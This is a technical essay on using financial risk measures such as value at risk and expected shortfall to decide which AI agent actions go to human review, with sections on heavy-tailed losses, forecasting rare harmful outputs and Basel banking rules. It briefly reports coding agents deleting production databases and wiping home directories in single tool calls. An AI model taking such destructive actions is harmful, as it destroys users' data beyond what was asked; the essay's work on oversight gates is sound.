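Most of the risk experts whom Nocera interviewed agreed with Taleb that value at risk does not measure extreme events, but they still defended it. In their view, the quantile marks where ordinary losses end. Banks have enough data on ordinary losses to estimate their probabilities and test the estimates. For losses beyond the quantile, the experts said, a bank should use stress tests, which estimate what would happen in a specified disaster, and plan how to survive one. Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at Morgan Stanley, called value at risk "a peacetime statistic" and argued that a firm that ignores the 99% of outcomes within the quantile will not have a business.

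On this view, the fault lay with executives and regulators who mistook the number for a worst case. Jorion's own definition, as Taleb quotes it, made that mistake easy because it describes value at risk as the "expected maximum loss (or worst loss)" within a given confidence interval. As Nocera correctly explains, a weekly 99% value at risk of $50 million is the most a portfolio should lose in 99% of weeks and the least it should lose in the other 1%. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* makes the same point by calling value at risk a "best of worst cases scenario".

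The best example for defenders of value at risk is Goldman Sachs. In December 2006 its mortgage business lost money ten days in a row. The amounts were small, but about 15 people met for three hours to review every position, value at risk and the other models, and to discuss their sense of the market. They decided to cut the firm's exposure to mortgages, and Goldman avoided the early losses that hit its rivals in 2007. Value at risk was one of several signals they used, and they could act on information it left out.

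This defence is persuasive for a bank but much weaker for a gate that uses only a quantile. Goldman's managers saw the positions as well as the number. The gate sends an action to review only if the quantile is too high, so a reckless deletion can run without review even if a reviewer would have recognised the danger at a glance. Small losses wouldn't give warning either, because the deletion in the example loses either nothing or $1,000,000. If the quantile covers only ordinary losses, as its defenders hold, the company needs a separate rule for the rest, perhaps one that sends every bulk deletion to review even when its value at risk is $0.

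## Heavy tails and the evidence that agent harms have them

The bulk deletion has only one possible loss, $1,000,000, so all of its expected harm lies beyond the 99th percentile. Most real mistakes can cause losses of many different sizes. For those, whether a quantile gate misses most of the expected harm depends on the shape of the tail, which is how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

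### The tail index

Under a normal distribution, large losses become rare very quickly. If losses centred on zero exceed $1,000 one time in 100, they exceed $2,000 only about one time in 600,000. Under a power law, large losses become rare much more slowly:

P(L > x) = (m / x)^a, for every x above m

Here m is the smallest loss that the law covers, and a is the tail index. Doubling a loss divides the chance of exceeding it by 2 to the power a, however large the loss is. If a is 1 and losses exceed $1,000 one time in 100, they exceed $2,000 one time in 200 and $4,000 one time in 400. If a is 3, these chances fall to one in 800 and one in 6,400. A smaller index means a heavier tail, in which a few extreme losses make up much of the total. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses a looser definition that requires the formula to hold only approximately, and only for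 very large losses.

Setting the formula equal to 0.01 and solving for x gives the 99th percentile, m × 100^(1/a). The 99.9th percentile is m × 1,000^(1/a), which is 10^(1/a) times as large. For the normal distribution centred on zero, the 99.9th percentile is only 1.33 times the 99th.

The expected shortfall takes one more step. Write q for the value at risk. Among the losses above q, the share that also exceed x is (m/x)^a divided by (m/q)^a, or (q/x)^a. This is the original law with q in place of m, so the tail beyond any point looks like a magnified copy of the whole. The average of these losses is q plus the area under (q/x)^a from q upwards. That area is q/(a − 1), so

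expected shortfall / value at risk = a / (a − 1), if a is above 1

If a is 1 or less, the area is infinite and so is the expected shortfall. For the normal distribution, the ratio at the 99% level is about 1.15.

By the same formulas, the share of the expected loss beyond the 99th percentile is 0.01^(1 − 1/a) if the power law covers all losses.

| Tail index | 99.9th percentile ÷ 99th | Expected shortfall ÷ value at risk | Share of expected loss beyond the 99th percentile |
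|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 8.1 | 11 | 66% |
| 1 | 10 | infinite | average is infinite |
| 0.7 | 27 | infinite | average is infinite |

With a tail index of 3, a quantile gate misses little, because 95% of the expected loss lies within the 99th percentile. Once the index falls below about 1.18, more than half of the expected loss lies beyond the 99th percentile.

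Chen and Wang defend models with an infinite average loss because these often fit the data better, although they accept that there is only so much money in the world to lose. The average of past losses is always finite, but it may keep growing without settling as more losses arrive.

### What a heavy tail does to past records

With an index of 1.1, even the average of 1,000 past losses can be far from the true average, because 53% of the expected loss comes from the largest 0.1% of losses. A record of 1,000 losses has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and its average is then much too low. If the record contains a very large loss, its average may be much too high.

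If the index is below 1, the typical average loss rises with the number of losses. At an index of 0.7, doubling the number of losses typically multiplies their total by about 2.7, and the total is on average only about 3.3 times the largest loss, however many losses there are.

The largest past loss is also a poor guide to the next. Suppose a company has the same large number of losses each year, all from the same power law with index a. The chance that next year's worst loss is more than k times this year's is about 1/(1 + k^a). The chance that it is more than ten times as large is 0.1% at an index of 3, 3% at 1.5, 9% at 1 and 17% at 0.7. If a company with an index of 0.7 prepared for a loss twice as large as this year's worst, it would have a 38% chance of a larger one next year.

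A company could estimate the index with the Hill estimator, which Chen and Wang describe. The company would take the k largest losses, divide each by the smallest of them, average the logarithms of these ratios and invert the result. For losses of $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $8 million and $16 million, the average logarithm is 1.39, so the estimated index is 0.72. If the largest loss were $160 million instead, the estimate would be 0.54.

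The standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of k, so distinguishing an index of 1.1 from 1 takes about 400 tail losses. Chen and Wang suggest using the top 1% to 5% of the data, so the company would need at least 8,000 losses in all. The difference matters because the expected shortfall is 11 times the value at risk when the index is 1.1 and infinite when it is 1.

*Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that, for heavy-tailed losses and high quantiles, the error in the estimated quantile is typically much smaller than the error in the expected shortfall. According to *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017), an expected shortfall estimated from N observations of a power law generally becomes unreliable for tail probabilities below c/N, where c is a constant. Estimating it at a probability ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as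 much data.

### Banks, data breaches and hacked protocols

Banks have for decades recorded operational losses, which are similar to the harms agents cause. These losses come from fraud, human error and failed systems rather than from market movements. A payment to the wrong account is an operational loss whether a clerk or an AI agent sends it.

In 2004 Moscadelli analysed operational losses that the Basel Committee had collected from banks in eight lines of business. Chen and Wang report that the estimated tail indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight were below 1, though only two significantly so at the 95% level. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examined what such heavy tails, and infinite-mean models in particular, mean for banks' risk management. The expected shortfall is six times the value at risk when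 the index is 1.2 and infinite when it is 0.7, which is one objection to using expected shortfall in place of value at risk.

Chen and Wang collect similar results for other losses like those an agent might cause. Researchers have estimated tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.65 for detected fraud in firms. Cost overruns in information technology projects can have an index of 1 or less.

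The most detailed of these studies, Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), covers 956 data breaches between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, and measures each by the number of personal records lost. The largest, at the retailer TJX, probably exposed more than 90 million records. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a power law with an index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The distribution was stable over the whole period and did not differ detectably among businesses, schools, government agencies and medical organisations.

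If the cost of a breach grows more slowly than the number of records, the tail is thinner in dollars than in records. For example, if cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.7, a tail index of 0.7 in records becomes 1 in dollars.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) finds far too few cyber catastrophes in the literature to establish whether their economic losses follow a power law. It proposes adding data on "cyber kittens", smaller events that also hit several organisations at once. This would supply many more cases, but it assumes that small and large events come from the same distribution, which is much of what we want to test.

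Decentralised finance is a closer comparison for an agent that makes payments, because its services are programs on a blockchain, so software moves the money and transfers are usually hard to reverse. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They analysed the losses from 601 technical exploits that an emergency mechanism, such as a pause, could in principle have addressed. These exploits cost $9.60 billion in total, and fewer than 50 of them caused about 80% of the losses.

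Elem and Talmon report a power-law exponent of about 1.33 but do not say which exponent they mean. If it is the tail index, the expected shortfall is about four times the value at risk. If it is the exponent of the probability density, which is larger than the tail index by 1, then the tail index is 0.33 and the largest exploit would typically make up more than half of the total losses. The largest hacks that the paper names, of $611 million and $570 million, are each about 6% of the total, so 1.33 is more plausible as the tail index.

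Both readings are uncertain because the power law may not fit the data. Elem and Talmon support the fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, and report a p-value below 0.001. But a small p-value in this test normally counts against the fitted distribution. The concentration of losses in a few exploits does not depend on the fit and is much better established than the exponent.

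### No one has measured the losses of AI agents

All of these figures are for other kinds of loss. Nobody has yet measured the loss distribution of AI agents' actions, so there is no tail index for them.

Insurers, the obvious source of data on agent losses, do not yet have records of closed claims for AI agents, according to Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They cite public cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted production databases and wiped home directories with single tool calls. To price such risks, they simulated 25,000 episodes and used 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents. They applied written rules to convert each run into an expected dollar loss, based on factors such as how reversible each action was and how valuable the customer's assets were.

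An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 such labels, which suggests that the rules are reasonable. Xu and colleagues also report that stopping or reviewing risky runs cut the 95% expected shortfall by 72% on the recorded runs. But the heaviness of the tail in these data comes from the rules and the assumed asset values, so the data cannot show how heavy the tail of real losses is.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers and insurers, argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Its examples run from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. Most of these concern what chatbots told people, so they are weak evidence about payments and deletions. A stronger point is that agents change faster than insurers can collect data. By the report's estimate, the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles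 roughly every four months. By the time a company had 8,000 losses, the early ones might come from agents that could do far less damage than current ones.

Incident databases have many more cases but lack the right measurements. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tracker covers AI and automated systems of all kinds and rates the severity of each harm on an ordered scale. Such ratings can show that one harm is worse than another, but estimating a tail index requires knowing how many times worse.

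Past records also omit harms that have not happened yet. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. This resembles Taleb's list of crisis scenarios but adds the probabilities a gate would need. Those probabilities would still be judgments, with no past cases to check them against.

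### Why the tails might be thinner

A company can limit what an agent is able to do, which it cannot do with an earthquake. It can keep backups, cap what one call can do, and narrow the agent's permissions. An agent with access to only one customer's records cannot leak everyone's. Xu and colleagues consider agents insurable only in defined roles with bounded permissions.

Maillart and Sornette's data partly support this argument. The size of the largest breaches increased roughly as the number of employees to the power 1.3, and the tail stopped at a ceiling for each size of organisation. Much of the heavy tail therefore comes from pooling organisations of very different sizes. Losses at a single company with a single agent would not necessarily have a tail index of 0.7.

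Below the ceiling, however, the chance of a breach seemed to fall only slowly as its size increased. Maillart and Sornette infer that, once someone has compromised an organisation, stealing many records takes little more effort than stealing a few. The same may well be true of an agent with broad permissions, since a command that deletes every account can be as short as one that deletes ten.

Expected shortfall therefore depends heavily on the level of the ceiling. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) gives formulas for the value at risk and expected shortfall of losses that have a ceiling but otherwise look as if their mean were infinite. For a simpler example, suppose that an action's losses have a tail index of 0.7 and a 99% value at risk of $10,000, and that any loss that would exceed the ceiling stops there. The value at risk is $10,000 whether the ceiling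 is $100,000, $1 million or $10 million, but the expected shortfall rises from about $43,000 to $109,000 to $241,000.

Caps work best for payments, where the tool can enforce a maximum in dollars. They are harder to set for an email or a change to access rights, because the number of messages or accounts does not determine the damage. Backups cannot undo a leak. A company can therefore reasonably expect thin tails where it has enforced a low ceiling on the loss itself. For actions with a wide reach, the best available evidence comes from banks and data breaches, where the tail index is often near or below 1. A company should assume a similar index for these actions until it has evidence of a thinner tail.

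### Extending a line beyond the data

A company needs to estimate the chance of a million-dollar deletion before it has suffered several. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides a way to extrapolate from smaller losses. If losses follow a power law, plotting the chance of exceeding a loss against the size of that loss, both on logarithmic scales, gives a straight line with a slope of −a. An analyst can fit this line to the largest known losses and extend it to larger ones.

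In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to the chance that a language model does something harmful. Testers may see no harmful answer in a thousand prompts, but users will send millions. A prompt that produced a harmless answer once may also produce a harmful one if tried often enough, so Jones and colleagues measured the probability p of the harmful output for each prompt. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then fitted a line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.

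Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 0.1% of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. On the line through these two points, −log p shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast probability is about 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

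The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, and nobody adapted their prompts to the model. The method also forecasts only probability, not cost. For the bulk deletion, it might help estimate the 0.5% chance of disaster but not the $1,000,000 cost.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the forecasts were badly wrong. They took real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, testing eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some of the deployment sizes they tried. At the worst deployment size for each model, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently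 easier or harder to forecast.

To explain such errors, Schwarzer and Niekum split the difference between the forecast and the true highest score into parts:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term is noise from not knowing how rare the highest test scores are. It has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and with ten scores it makes forecasts too high on average. The curvature term arises when the tail bends away from a straight line. If high scores are more common than the line implies, the forecast is too low. The remainder is negligible for some shapes of tail, but not for a power law or for scores with an upper limit.

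The occupancy term matters most for an agent with many kinds of action. It appears when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test set lacks. If 0.5% of an agent's actions are bulk deletions, a random sample of 100 actions has a 61% chance of containing none. A line fitted to the riskiest refunds in a sample with no deletions would forecast only refunds, even if it fitted them well.

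The direction of the error can also depend on the size of the test set. For one small model and a similar score, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. The result for all eleven models shows that the method can fail badly on real prompts, but not that it always underestimates risk.

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum retrained the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, made the forecast, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. This retraining could make a model predictable by making it more dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the highest probability of leaking a secret rose from about 11% to over 50% while the forecast improved. Their main method therefore uses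 only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

In a game where a small language model must keep a password secret, this method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to be safer reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the method reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to do the task well. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of about 3 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

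The first attempts on the toxic prompts had seemed far more successful, but the retrained models mostly produced asterisks instead of usable replies. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied at the wrong point in the reply. The gentler version corrected this, and its models answered ordinary prompts normally.

The retrained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. For the language models, the risk score used only the first word or word fragment of a reply, whereas an agent may take several tool calls to cause harm. A company that rents a model usually cannot retrain it this way, but it could still use the forecast if its tests resembled deployment closely enough in the tail.

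Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a forecast can fail even when the test and deployment distributions closely resemble each other overall. Suppose that, in a deployment of a million inputs, two in a million are of a new, very dangerous kind. The two distributions are then almost identical by standard measures, but the highest deployment score can be far above any forecast. The company could compensate if it had a limit on how much more common high scores are in deployment than in testing. If they were at most ten times as common, it could forecast for ten times as many inputs, but it would have to justify that factor of ten for inputs it had never seen.

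## Expected shortfall as a replacement for value at risk

Value at risk ignores the size of losses beyond its percentile, and the usual remedy is expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR). This is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, or in another stated share. It is higher for the deletion than for the refund. Bank regulators have adopted it in place of value at risk, though few banks have chosen to calculate it.

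### Averaging the worst 1%

Out of 10,000 bulk deletions, about 50 lose $1,000,000 each and the rest lose nothing. The worst 1% consists of those 50 and another 50 that lose nothing, so its average loss is about $500,000. Out of 10,000 refunds, about 200 lose $100 each, so the worst 1% has an average loss of $100.

| Action | Worst 100 of 10,000 cases | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
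|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 100 lose $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Deletion | 50 lose $1,000,000, 50 lose nothing | $0 | $500,000 |
| Access change | 5 lose $1,000,000, 95 lose nothing | $0 | $50,000 |

With a limit of $500 on expected shortfall, the gate lets refunds run and sends deletions and access changes to review.

The exact definition needs some care. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that it equals the average of the value at risk over all levels from α to 100%:

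expected shortfall at level α = 1/(1 − α) × the integral of VaR at level u, for u from α to 1

The deletion's value at risk is $0 from the 99% level up to 99.5% and $1,000,000 above that, which again averages $500,000. Averaging only the losses above the value at risk would instead give $1,000,000, because the only loss above $0 is the disaster. Averaging the losses *at or above* the value at risk would give $5,000, because every outcome is at or above $0. Both shortcuts agree with the proper definition when the loss distribution has no jumps, but most of an agent's actions lose exactly nothing, which creates a very large jump at $0.

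If an action loses M dollars with probability p, and p is at most 1%, its 99% expected shortfall is 100 × p × M. For such rare harms, expected shortfall therefore ranks actions in the same order as average loss. When p is above 1%, expected shortfall stays at M however likely the loss becomes. If a fault raises the share of wrong $100 refunds from 2% to 20%, both expected shortfall and value at risk stay at $100. A company that uses either measure should also watch the average loss.

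### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate expected shortfall without finding the quantile first. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000. For a loss L,

expected shortfall at level α = the minimum over c of [c + (average of max(L − c, 0)) / (1 − α)]

We can think of c as money set aside in advance. Each dollar set aside costs $1, and at the 99% level each dollar of average loss beyond the reserve costs $100. Adding a dollar to the reserve therefore saves $100 times the chance that the loss exceeds the reserve. This is worth doing as long as that chance is above 1%, so the best reserve is the value at risk.

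For the refund, a reserve of $0 gives 100 × $2 = $200, a reserve of $50 gives $150, and a reserve of $100 gives the minimum, $100. For the deletion, a reserve of $0 gives 100 × $5,000 = $500,000. Each dollar added to that reserve would cost a dollar and save only 50 cents, so $0 is the best reserve.

The expression in brackets is convex in c, so a search for its minimum can't get stuck in a false one. It can also be computed directly from a list of simulated losses, and linear programming can then often find the decision with the lowest expected shortfall. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a distribution without jumps, but Acerbi and Tasche showed that the formula also holds with jumps. Any fixed c gives a figure at least as high as the true expected shortfall.

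### Four axioms for a measure of risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of losses they are:

| Axiom | Requirement | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | An action that loses at least as much in every outcome has at least as much risk | Yes | Yes |
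| Translation invariance | Adding a certain loss of $10 adds $10 to the risk | Yes | Yes |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every loss doubles the risk | Yes | Yes |
| Subadditivity | The risk of a sum is never more than the sum of the risks | No | Yes |

Acerbi and Tasche proved that expected shortfall meets all four axioms for a coherent risk measure, provided the average loss is finite. Value at risk fails only subadditivity, so it can assign a group of actions a higher risk than the sum of the risks it assigns to each action.

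Artzner and colleagues also showed that scenario-based methods can produce any coherent measure. These methods use a set of ways to assign probabilities to the outcomes, calculate the average loss under each, and keep the largest. For expected shortfall at the 99% level, the set contains every assignment that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as it really is. The probability of the deletion's disaster can rise from 0.5% to 50%, which gives an expected shortfall of $500,000. The probability of the refund's error can rise from 2% to 100%, which gives $100.

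A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of human actions obeys the same restriction, since it makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was for the human. Its expected harm is therefore at most the 99% expected shortfall of the human's harm. If human clerks' losses are distributed like the refund's, this limit is $100 per action, half the $200 we get by multiplying their average loss by 100.

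Positive homogeneity is the most debatable axiom for a company with limited money. If the deletion could lose $1 billion instead of $1 million, its expected shortfall would rise a thousandfold, to $500 million. But a loss a thousand times larger may be far more than a thousand times worse if the company cannot survive it. The entropic risk measure does not satisfy this axiom, and the risk it assigns to the deletion would rise far more than a thousandfold.

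### Infinite averages, scarce data and single records

Expected shortfall is infinite if the tail index is 1 or less, as it often seems to be for operational and cyber losses. A bank cannot hold infinite capital, but a gate could send an action with infinite expected shortfall to review. However, an estimate from past losses will always be finite, even when the true expected shortfall is infinite.

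Expected shortfall takes more data to estimate, even when the average loss is finite. Yamai and Yoshiba, economists at the Bank of Japan, found in 2002 that with heavy-tailed losses it needs a larger sample than value at risk for the same accuracy. The deletion example shows why this may matter less than it seems. From 1,000 past deletions, a company would estimate the 99% value at risk as $0 about 99% of the time. Its estimate of the expected shortfall would be $100,000 times the number of disasters in the sample, counting at most ten, and would fall between $200,000 and $900,000 about 93% of the time. That range is wide, but any figure in it would send the deletion to review, whereas a value at risk of $0 would let it run.

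The access change is harder, because 1,000 past cases probably contain no disaster. The estimated expected shortfall is then $0 too.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) raised the related objection that a few extreme observations can greatly change an estimate of expected shortfall. They showed that subadditivity conflicts with robustness to such observations. Suppose a sample of 1,000 deletions contains five disasters recorded at $1 million each, and someone corrects one of them to $10 million. The estimated expected shortfall rises from $500,000 to $1.4 million, while the value at risk stays at $0.

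If the correction is right, the estimate should change, and value at risk stays stable only because it ignores the size of losses beyond the cutoff. If the $10 million is a typing error, the objection is fair. But only the ten largest records, those beyond the cutoff, affect the estimate in this sample, and a person can check them by hand.

### Changing the verdict halfway through a task

Expected shortfall can also give conflicting rankings of the same options at different points in a task. Suppose an agent moves customer records to a new system and finds damaged records in 2% of runs. In those runs, it can either restore an old backup, which is certain to lose $90,000 of recent work, or repair the records in place, which has a 1% chance of losing $100,000.

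Before the task starts, a plan to repair any damage has a 0.02% chance of losing $100,000, so its 99% expected shortfall is $2,000. A plan to restore the backup instead has a 2% chance of losing $90,000, so its expected shortfall is $90,000. But once the agent finds damage, the expected shortfall is $100,000 for repairing and $90,000 for restoring. With a limit of $95,000, the gate would then block the repair it would have approved at the start, and let the agent restore the backup and lose $90,000.

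To prevent this, *Dynamic coherent risk measures* adds an axiom called dynamic consistency, which requires that judgements made at different times do not contradict each other. Recursive risk measures satisfy it. They first calculate the risk of the last step for each situation the agent might be in at that point, then treat the results as the losses of the step before. Under such a measure, the repair plan has a 2% chance of a "loss" of $100,000, so its risk is $100,000 from the start, compared with $90,000 for restoring.

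The verdict no longer changes, but it consistently and wrongly favors restoring, which loses $1,800 per run on average, over repairing, which loses $20. Each step can multiply the weight of a bad outcome by 100, so after a few steps the recursive figure can be close to the worst possible loss.

The entropic risk measure is consistent without this extra caution, because applying it step by step gives the same result as applying it once to the whole task. With γ at one millionth, as in the earlier example, its value for repairing is about $21 before the task and $1,051 after the agent finds damage, well below its value for restoring at both points. This consistency is a good reason to prefer it for long tasks. However, it is infinite for power laws with any tail index unless the losses have a ceiling.

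### Basel's switch, and why few banks use it

The Basel Committee's January 2016 capital rules for trading, revised in 2019, replaced value at risk at the 99% level with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. The lower level keeps the two measures about equal when tails are thin. For a normal distribution centred on zero, value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall is 2.34. For a power law, expected shortfall is 11% higher than value at risk at a tail index of 3, 63% higher at 1.5 and nearly five times as high at 1.1.

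The lower level also leaves more data in the tail. In a year of 250 trading days, about six fall in the worst 2.5% and only two or three in the worst 1%. At 97.5%, the refund's expected shortfall is $80 and the deletion's is $200,000, so the deletion still correctly ranks as riskier.

A bank has to calculate expected shortfall for these rules only if it uses its own model. Otherwise it uses the standardised approach, in which regulators supply the formulas and the risk weights. That approach usually requires more capital, but a model has to clear several hurdles:

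- Each trading desk's model must pass a backtest, and a second test that compares the model's daily profits and losses with those from the bank's own pricing systems.
- For risks with too few real price observations, the bank must use a stress scenario in place of the model, which can add a lot of capital.
- A floor limits how far models can reduce the bank's total requirement below the standardised one.

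A bank can therefore pay for a model and still save little capital. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both chose the standardised approach. FRTB, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, is the Basel reform. Most of these hurdles concern how models are tested and how much capital they save, so the banks' reluctance is only weak evidence against expected shortfall itself.

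The United States had not switched to expected shortfall by the middle of 2026, which is why JPMorgan Chase was still disclosing a 99% figure. US regulators proposed rules that year that were more favourable to internal models. *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds* (Bautzer, 2026) reports an estimate by Isda, the trade body for derivatives dealers, that the changes cut the capital hit from internal models by 59%. But the proposal had no deadline, and *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) warned that without one, risk teams would struggle to get the resources to start work.

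Europe has been reacting to the American proposal. The EU granted temporary relief in June, but this did little to encourage the use of models, according to Bautzer (2026) in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*. The European Commission had already said it would work on permanent changes to keep European banks level with American ones (Wilkes (2026), *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). By December, dealers wanted the EU to adopt most of the US framework (Wilkes (2026), *Made in Europe*).

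*BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* (Devasabai, 2026) reported in April that the UK was reviewing the US and EU proposals before completing its own rules for models. In September, market-risk experts said that small differences still gave banks more reason to adopt models under the US rules (Wilkes, 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*). Even a reform on American lines may not change much, since risk managers expected only a small rise in the use of models, on a limited number of desks (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

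### Limits on expected shortfall for AI systems

Researchers have built three methods that set an AI system's threshold so that expected shortfall, rather than average loss, stays within a limit. The methods could in principle set a gate's threshold, but none of the experiments involved an agent making tool calls.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit the toxicity of a language model's answers. For each prompt, the model writes several answers and an automatic scorer rates them. The system may use only answers that score below a threshold. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among those answers, so raising the threshold never lowers the loss.

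To choose the threshold, the method estimates the expected shortfall from prompts with human ratings and adds a margin for sampling error. It then takes the highest threshold for which this total stays within the limit both there and at every lower threshold. With enough rated prompts, the true expected shortfall is within the limit with a probability of about 95%, however poorly the automatic scorer agrees with people. This guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes exact only as the sample grows, but two more cautious versions hold for any sample size.

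They tested the method on 10,000 prompts and answers from Llama 2 7B, using 6,000 of the prompts for calibration. All three versions kept the expected shortfall within the limit on the remaining prompts, and the asymptotic version needed the fewest attempts to find an acceptable answer. However, the "human" ratings came from another toxicity classifier, and the highest level tested was 90%. That level covers the worst 10% of the calibration prompts, or 600 of them, while a 99% level would cover only 60. The guarantee may also fail if users send different kinds of prompt from those in the calibration set.

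*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) uses the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula to get a guarantee on expected shortfall that holds for any sample size. The method fixes the reserve c in advance and replaces every loss L with c + max(L − c, 0)/(1 − α). The average of these replacements is never below the expected shortfall, so limiting that average with ordinary conformal risk control also limits the expected shortfall. The usual conditions apply, including exchangeable cases and a known maximum loss.

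At the 99% level, limiting the expected shortfall to $10,000 takes at least as much data as limiting the average loss to $100. If an episode can lose $1,000,000, this requires at least 9,999 logged episodes.

Yeh and colleagues also train the model with the limit applied, so that it learns to perform well under that constraint. In one experiment, a model predicted electricity prices and a battery operator traded on the predictions. The method scaled the trades down until the expected shortfall met the limit. The expected shortfall stayed within the limit on the test data at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, and training with the limit improved the average result by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with adding it afterwards. But the guarantee assumes a maximum loss, which was set at 100 because the trades in the training and validation data had never lost more. A larger loss on a later day would break that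 assumption.

Both methods assume that the future resembles the past. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop this assumption. Their controller sets a threshold, observes the loss L, and calculates c + max(L − c, 0)/(1 − α). It tightens the threshold if the result is above the target and loosens it if the result is below, updating c as it goes. Even if an adversary chooses each loss after seeing the threshold, the expected shortfall of the whole sequence of T losses will exceed the target by at most a constant divided by the square root of T.

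The controller was tested on answers from Llama 3.2-3B that were made more toxic over time, and on a portfolio of US shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. In both tests, the realised expected shortfall stayed close to the target, although it rose modestly during market crises. The main results are for the 85% level, and the highest level tested was 90%.

At 99%, the constant is very large. For losses between $0 and $1,000,000, the proof allows an excess of up to about $2.6 billion divided by the square root of T. This bound excludes nothing until it falls below $1,000,000, which takes about 6.6 million actions, or almost two years at 10,000 actions a day. Reducing it to $10,000 would take 66 billion actions, or about 18,000 years at the same rate. The controller may do much better in practice, since the proof covers the worst possible sequence, but a company could not rely on the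 guarantee.

### One catastrophe within the limit

All three methods assume that losses have a maximum. Without one, the formula from Yeh and colleagues would rule out every action that could lose money, and the constant in the online guarantee would be infinite. The 2025 toxicity method's margin for sampling error would also be unreliable for heavy-tailed losses, because it depends on their variance, which is infinite when the tail index is 2 or less. Toxicity ratings avoid this problem because their maximum is 1. A company that measures losses in dollars has to supply the maximum itself, and the largest loss so far is a poor estimate of it.

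Even with a correct maximum, a limit on a long-run average can permit a disastrous loss. Over 100 days the customer-service agent performs 1,000,000 actions, so the worst 1% consists of 10,000 actions. A single loss of $50 million adds only $5,000 to their average. If the limit is $10,000 and the other actions in the worst 1% average less than $5,000, the agent has stayed within its limit. The online controller would tighten the threshold only after the loss.

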